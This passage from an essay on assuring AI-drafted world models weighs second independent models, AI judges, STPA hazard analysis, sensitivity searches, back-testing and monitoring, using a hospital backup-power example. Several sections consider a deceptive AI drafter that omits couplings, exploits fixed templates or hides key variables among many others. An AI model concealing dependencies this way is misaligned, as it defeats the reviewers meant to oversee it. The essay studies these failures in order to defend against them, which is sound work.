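| Drafter's model omits it | 7 | 13 |

The two models differ on 14 couplings. The second modeller is wrong about 7 of them, and the drafter is wrong about the other 7. Suppose different definitions or rounding also cause differences in 20 of the remaining 86 couplings. Reviewers would then have to investigate 34 differences to find the drafter's 7 errors, and they might start to assume that every difference is harmless.

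Actual alarm rates could be higher. When Maji had each AI read the original rules of 96 clinical trials, two copies of GPT-4.1-mini agreed on 59 percent of the documents that could be compared. They contradicted each other on 26 percent, and one left something out on 14 percent. A newer pair, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini, agreed on only 34 percent and contradicted each other on 43 percent. The rules were short texts containing numerical limits, and both AIs had to use the same list of variable names.

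The experiment probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the two AIs had different instructions. The first had to follow the wording literally, and the second had to infer what the doctors intended. If a rule mentioned "elderly patients", the first would find no age cutoff, but the second might write "65 or older". Nobody checked which reading was right.

A weak second modeller also causes disagreements by leaving things out. When the even smaller GPT-4.1-nano wrote the programs, it picked up on average only 44 percent of the variables in the specification, and agreement fell to 14 percent. Developers who use an older, more trusted AI as the second modeller may therefore get a long list of its own omissions.

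Preparation can prevent some false alarms. In a forerunner of the 1986 experiment, programs seemed to fail because they did the same arithmetic in a different order and rounded differently. Knight and Leveson therefore gave every student the same function for comparing numbers. Agreed definitions and tolerances do the same for world models. Reviewers can also start with disagreements that change the safety verdict, and leave those that only change a number well within the limit for later.

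Somebody then has to adjudicate, and an AI judge may not be neutral. Goel and colleagues had language models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after a correction for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. An AI from the drafter's family might similarly be too easily convinced by the drafter's explanation.

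The adjudicator should be a person or team that built neither model and can block approval until somebody has explained the difference. The Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators had a warning of this kind, but nobody had to resolve it. Railway engineers in Gothenburg were stricter, running two signalling programs and turning the signals red if the results differed. Developers of a world model could likewise treat a plan as unsafe while the models disagree. This will delay many safe plans, and a developer in a hurry will be tempted to relax the rule.

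### Who should build the second model?

Cost used to be the main objection to making a second decomposition. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), writing N independent versions of a program costs about N times as much as writing one, but language models have made programs much cheaper to create. World models have presumably become cheaper too, so when an AI builds the second one, the largest expense is adjudicating between the two.

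| Second modeller | Cost of the model | Independence | If the drafter is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI from the same family | Low | Weakest if it is the same model; mixed results for different models in a family | It may share the drafter's aims and leave out the same coupling without any communication |
| AI from another developer | Low | Errors still overlap, by an amount that depends on the pair and the task | It is less likely to share the drafter's aims, but may share its blind spots |
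| Human team | High | Probably the best, though nobody has measured it for world models | It has no reason to help the drafter, but can miss what the drafter hid well |

A second AI from the same family is still useful for catching careless mistakes, because two runs of one model often differ. In the Maji experiment, the copies contradicted each other on about a quarter of the documents. But a second AI from the same family is the wrong choice against a deceptive drafter, which can also estimate what a copy of itself will overlook by considering what it would overlook.

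People aren't independent of each other either, as the missile programs showed, and the texts that language models learned from will contain some of the same blind spots. A human team also loses much of its independence if it relies on an AI assistant from the drafter's model family to summarise the sources.

With a limited budget, it is probably best to have another developer's AI build a model of the whole system and a small human team model only the parts that must not fail together. For the hospital, the team could list everything that might stop both supplies and estimate how often each cause occurs, without describing the grid in detail. Knight and Leveson expected software projects to make a similar choice and duplicate only their most critical functions.

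A second model can also be deliberately simpler. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a self-driving car whose main system recognises an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A separate safety system with a cruder model detects only an obstacle, and changes lanes. The simpler model can be useful without being right about the box, but it makes false alarms more likely. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) warns that it is difficult to manage diverse models without false alarms.

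### What agreement is worth

Agreement between models is evidence that a design is correct, and sometimes strong evidence. Alvanaki and colleagues asked models from four AI families to design hardware for 78 tasks, and used a formal tool to find designs that behave identically for every possible input. The most common design was correct for 63 percent of the 70 tasks they could evaluate. All four families arrived at that design for only 19 of those tasks (27 percent). It was correct for 18 of the 19 (95 percent), and for the other, all four had agreed on a wrong design.

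In the example with 100 couplings, agreement between the two models is much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Before anyone builds a second model, there is a 20 percent chance that the drafter has missed a particular coupling. The two models agree about 86 of the 100 couplings, but both have missed 13 of those, so agreement reduces the chance only to 15 percent. Someone who assumed independent errors would calculate 6 percent.

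Reviewers therefore can't multiply the two models' chances of error. Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to assume that two systems that each fail once in ten thousand uses will fail together once in a hundred million. Nobody can test so low a rate directly, and Bloomfield and Rushby see no strong reason to believe it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached the same conclusion about separately written programs in systems that must almost never fail. Modest claims are easier to support, because developers can plant known couplings in test systems and count how often both modellers miss them.

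If the two decompositions agree, reviewers can conclude that the safety verdict doesn't depend on the drafter's boundaries alone, and that the second modeller also missed any coupling the drafter left out, or thought it too weak to matter. This agreement is more reassuring if the second modeller has a good record of finding deliberately planted couplings, especially hard ones.

Agreement also can't reveal an error in what both modellers received. If the outage records cover only cool summers, two honest models may both predict that the hospital is safe. If the specification omits the switch between the supplies, both models can meet it even though the wards lose power. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes the same point about software, where using several different AI models doesn't protect against a mistake in the specification they all follow.

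## Which other checks look at the whole model or at the boundaries?

Other checks don't require a second model. People can set the module boundaries before the AI drafts anything, or review modules together afterwards. They can also work backwards from possible accidents, or compare the assembled model with what happens in the world.

### Fixing the boundaries in advance

If a regulator or a group of experts chooses the modules and interfaces first, the drafter only fills them in, so it can't leave temperature off an interface that already includes it.

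People choose bad boundaries too, as *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) showed with a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, makes new versions of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and lists all the versions alphabetically. The obvious division has a module for each step: reading, shifting, sorting and printing. In Parnas's alternative, each module hides one design decision from the others, such as how to store the text.

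The two divisions could produce the same running program. But programmers who change how the text is packed into memory have to alter every module under the obvious division and only one under the alternative. Under the obvious division, a reader also has to know something about the other steps to understand the printing module. Parnas judged that people could understand this division only as a whole, though he called this judgement subjective. He also thought most programmers would choose roughly this division, so a human committee might well pick boundaries that make separate review harder.

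He advised starting with a list of decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and designing a module around each. For a world model, experts could list the assumptions they trust least, such as how equipment behaves in extreme heat.

Parnas also wanted interfaces to reveal as little as possible, which helps programmers change one module without disturbing the others. Safety reviewers should be more careful with this advice, because a whole system can depend on an internal detail, as the Ariane rocket depended on the limit of 32,767 in its navigation unit. A module can hide how it calculates a result, but its interface should state the conditions under which the result holds.

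An AI that has studied thousands of power grids may choose better module boundaries than the committee. Developers could let it propose changes and have someone other than the module reviewers decide whether to accept them. They could also let it add variables to the interfaces but never remove any, although a dishonest AI might then hide the important variables among hundreds of others.

Fixing the boundaries in advance takes expert time before there is anything to review. It also lets a deceptive drafter exploit whatever the fixed boundaries leave out. If the official template omits temperature, the drafter can hide the heatwave without choosing any boundaries.

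### Reviewing modules together

Forty modules form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. If checking each one took 20 minutes, one person working full time would need about six and a half weeks for the pairs and more than a year and a half for the groups of three.

Checking parts only in pairs can completely miss a dependence among them. Suppose three parts fail in the patterns 100, 010, 001 and 111, where 1 means that a part fails, and each pattern has probability 1/4. Each part then fails half the time, and any two fail together only in the pattern 111, which has probability 1/4. That equals 1/2 × 1/2, so every pair is independent. But all three parts also fail together with probability 1/4, twice the 1/8 that full independence would give.

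This happens because each part fails exactly when the other two are in the same state, a pattern nobody can see by looking at only two parts.

Checking pairs still limits the probability of a triple failure, because three parts can't all fail more often than two of them do. Suppose a hospital has three supplies that each fail with probability 0.01 a month, and reviewers have established that every pair is independent. The probability that all three fail in a month is then at most 0.0001. That is well within the limit of 0.001, so reviewers don't have to study the three together. They would have to if the limit were 0.00001, because full independence would give a probability of 0.000001, but the true probability could be a hundred times higher.

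Reviewers can save time by checking possible shared causes instead of groups of modules. A table of 15 causes and 40 modules has 600 cells, and an expert marks each cell where the cause affects the module. In the row for heatwaves, the expert would mark the mains, the generator and any third supply that heat affects. The table covers groups of any size, but only for causes that somebody thought to list.

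Software can do part of the joint review. Bloomfield and Rushby recall the expert systems of the 1980s, which drew conclusions from collections of rules. Rules that were reasonable individually could be inconsistent or incomplete together, which was one reason these systems fell out of use. A program can often detect that two modules contradict each other, but checking for contradictions won't reveal a missing connection, because the omission doesn't create one.

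### Working back from the accident

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method of hazard analysis that Leveson developed, starts from the harm and looks for ways it could come about. Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, applied it to a backup cooling system for spent fuel at Finland's Loviisa nuclear power plant:

1. Analysts name the loss they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to it. At Loviisa, the loss was fuel melting in the storage pool, and one hazard was the water boiling down to the top of the fuel.
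2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback each controller gets.
3. For every control action, they ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, to take it, to take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. For example, an operator might not connect a water source.
4. They look for reasons why this could happen. They also look for ways in which the right action could fail, such as air in the feed line breaking the pump because nobody can reach the bleed valve during a severe accident.

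For the hospital, the analysis would start with wards that have no power and trace their connections to the generator. This leads to the switch, even if the specification and both world models omit it.

Bloomfield and Rushby add that people often draw the boundary of the whole system too narrowly, around a machine and its immediate users. They cite STPA studies of a prescription-drug monitoring system and of face recognition in criminal justice, both of which found previously unrecognised hazards.

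At Loviisa, STPA found all 40 failure modes that an existing analysis of 27 components had listed, and it described human errors in more detail. But Koivisto concluded that it offered little benefit for the extra time and produced many scenarios with no way to rank them. Experts found the control diagram the most useful part because it combined information from many documents in one picture. Engineers had already analysed this fairly simple system well, so there may have been little left to find.

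In a controlled experiment, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with fault trees and with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each component can fail. Three groups of seven students used each method once, on train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They had to identify safety requirements for the software:

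| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first of these measures recall, but its denominator is the total number of requirements that the students reported across the three methods. The three shares therefore add up to 100 percent and don't show what proportion of the real hazards anyone found. STPA produced about a third more requirements than FMEA in about a quarter more time. Its users might have found more if each session had lasted longer than two hours.

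*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) repeats Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA takes less time than older methods. The students' results and the Loviisa study suggest the opposite, though experienced analysts working on complex software might do better. The paper also suggests using language models to handle STPA's extensive documentation. That could reduce the work, but if the drafter's own model drew the control diagram, it could leave out the same things again.

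The evidence most relevant to hidden couplings comes from a study of a nuclear coolant-injection system. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* lists it as a blind study, in which analysts used several methods to see which could identify a real accident. Thomas (2018), in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, told the US nuclear regulator that STPA had found the problem, although no component had failed. The analysis identified a dangerous command to open a turbine's valve further when the turbine was already running too fast, and a late signal from another part of the system was among the possible causes. This shows that STPA can find a coupling between working parts, but one success doesn't establish how often it will. Thomas also helped write the STPA handbook, so he isn't a neutral judge.

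Researchers have also started applying STPA to advanced AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends it for finding hazards in the wider system around a model, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses it to examine how people could lose control of AI. Developers could use STPA to analyse module review itself. The dangerous action would be approving an unfaithful model, and one likely cause is that reviewers get all their feedback about the model from the drafter.

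### Which missing dependence would change the verdict?

A quantitative search can supply the ranking that STPA lacks. Reviewers take the drafter's model, add a dependence that the drafter didn't declare, and increase its strength until the plan fails the safety specification. This resembles Li and colleagues' sensitivity objection, except that the modules stay correct and only the connection between them changes.

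In the hospital model, independence gives a risk of 0.0001 and the limit is 0.001, so a covariance of 0.0009 is enough to reach the limit. Suppose a shared cause occurs in a fraction q of months and gives each supply a probability r of failing in those months. If each supply still fails in 1 percent of months overall, the covariance is:

Cov = q × (r − 0.01)² / (1 − q)

Setting this to 0.0009 shows how severe a cause has to be:

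| How often the cause occurs | Failure probability at which the plan reaches its limit |
|---|---|
| One month in 10 | 10% |
| One month in 50 | 22% |
| One month in 200 | 43% |
| One month in 1,000 | 96% |

A cause that occurs less often than about once in 91 years can't change the verdict on its own, even if it always knocks out both supplies. Neither can one that occurs in more than a tenth of months, because to do so it would have to cause more failures than the records show. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on causes between those extremes, such as heatwaves, floods and fuel shortages, although several causes can add up.

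A program could run this test on all 780 pairs of modules without information about what they describe. It would also have to test larger groups wherever three or more parts back each other up. The result is a list of the dependences that matter, which experts can investigate. The search can't find a component missing from the model, and if the drafter understated the failure rates, the thresholds will be wrong.

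The auditing tools in Ammann's plan have a similar purpose, but no one seems to have published measurements of how well searching for dependencies that change the verdict works on AI-written world models.

### Testing the model against past data

Developers can withhold some records from the drafter and check whether the finished model predicts them. Like the earlier count of pump failures, this *back-testing* can expose an error anywhere in the model, but only if the events are common enough.

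The hospital's true blackout risk is 0.0032 a month, so developers would need about 935 months of records to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one blackout. Ten years of records from eight similar hospitals would be enough. A single blackout still wouldn't rule out the drafter's figure of 0.0001 a month, because at that rate there would be a 9 percent chance of at least one blackout in the same period.

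Testing cannot rule out much rarer disasters. For passenger aircraft, the tolerable rate is about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about a 50 percent chance of running for another n hours without failure. Testing for a billion hours would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once.

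Prior knowledge can reduce this burden. If engineers are 95 percent confident that a system contains no faults, n hours without a failure can support a prediction of about 10n more failure-free hours. But that confidence has to come from examining the design. For a world model, that means the module-by-module review, so reviewers would be assuming the review had worked to justify a shorter test of whether it had.

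Using the model can also create conditions that the records don't cover, because planners tend to pick plans whose dangers the model omits. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned world models, points out that a model may contain everything it needs for its task and still lack a fact that matters for safety. In the hospital, a planner whose model omits heat might take a third supply out of service every July because maintenance is cheaper then. If the hospital has never done that, its records won't show the danger.

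*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) makes a related distinction between prediction and causation. A model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but engineers also need to know how safety changes when visibility deteriorates. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes representing such questions with models that state causes, uncertainties and operating conditions in a form that machines can check. Engineers could use the same model to analyse hazards, derive safety requirements and monitor the system in use. The examples come from self-driving cars.

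In the hospital example, a causal model would let reviewers set the temperature to 40 °C and see what happens to both supplies. If the generator didn't react, an expert could ask why. But someone still has to include temperature in the model and decide what it affects, and that could again be the drafter.

### Monitoring the model in use

After approval, developers can keep checking whether the world behaves as the model predicts. Ammann's plan includes this as an extra layer of protection. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) proposes that a system also check whether current evidence supports the assumptions behind its safety measures. If it doesn't, the system should gather more information, revise its conclusion or refrain from acting. For example, a safety claim might assume that the generator room stays below 35 °C. If the thermometer breaks, the system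 no longer has current evidence for that assumption, even if the room is cool.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend watching lesser claims whose failure gives an early warning, such as whether a self-driving car keeps a metre away from pedestrians. To find the hidden coupling before a blackout, the hospital could track how hot the generator room gets and how often the generator starts late. It could also test the generator on hot days. If each test had a 40 percent chance of failing, five tests would have about a 92 percent chance of revealing the problem.

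A monitor that relies on the drafter's model may inherit its errors. As Bloomfield and Rushby put it, "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model." Where possible, they recommend simple guards that engineers can verify separately, such as a conventional navigation system that keeps an AI-controlled drone inside a permitted area. The hospital's guard could be a rule to bring in a mobile generator whenever forecasters expect extreme heat. The rule would cost money on many days when nothing goes wrong, and it wouldn't help with a danger nobody had foreseen.

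A person or system also has to act on a warning in time. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across its path. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching her classification between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and never correctly predicted where she was going.

### Which checks work well together?

Hazard analysis is best done before anyone fixes the boundaries, because experts can use the accidents it describes to identify which variables the interfaces need. It can also reveal a missing switch, which the search for dependences that change the verdict can't. That search is still useful for finding which scenarios in a long list matter most.

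The search also makes joint review practical. If only 12 of the 780 pairs can change the verdict, reviewers can spend three weeks on each and still use less time than they would by spending 20 minutes on every group of three. They should also review larger groups where the safety limit depends on more than two backups.

Records and experiments can then show whether a dependence reaches the threshold found in the search. If the data can't rule that out, developers can use a conservative bound or ask for an independent second decomposition of that part of the model. They can also change the plan, for example by cooling the generator room and monitoring the temperature to check that the cooling works.
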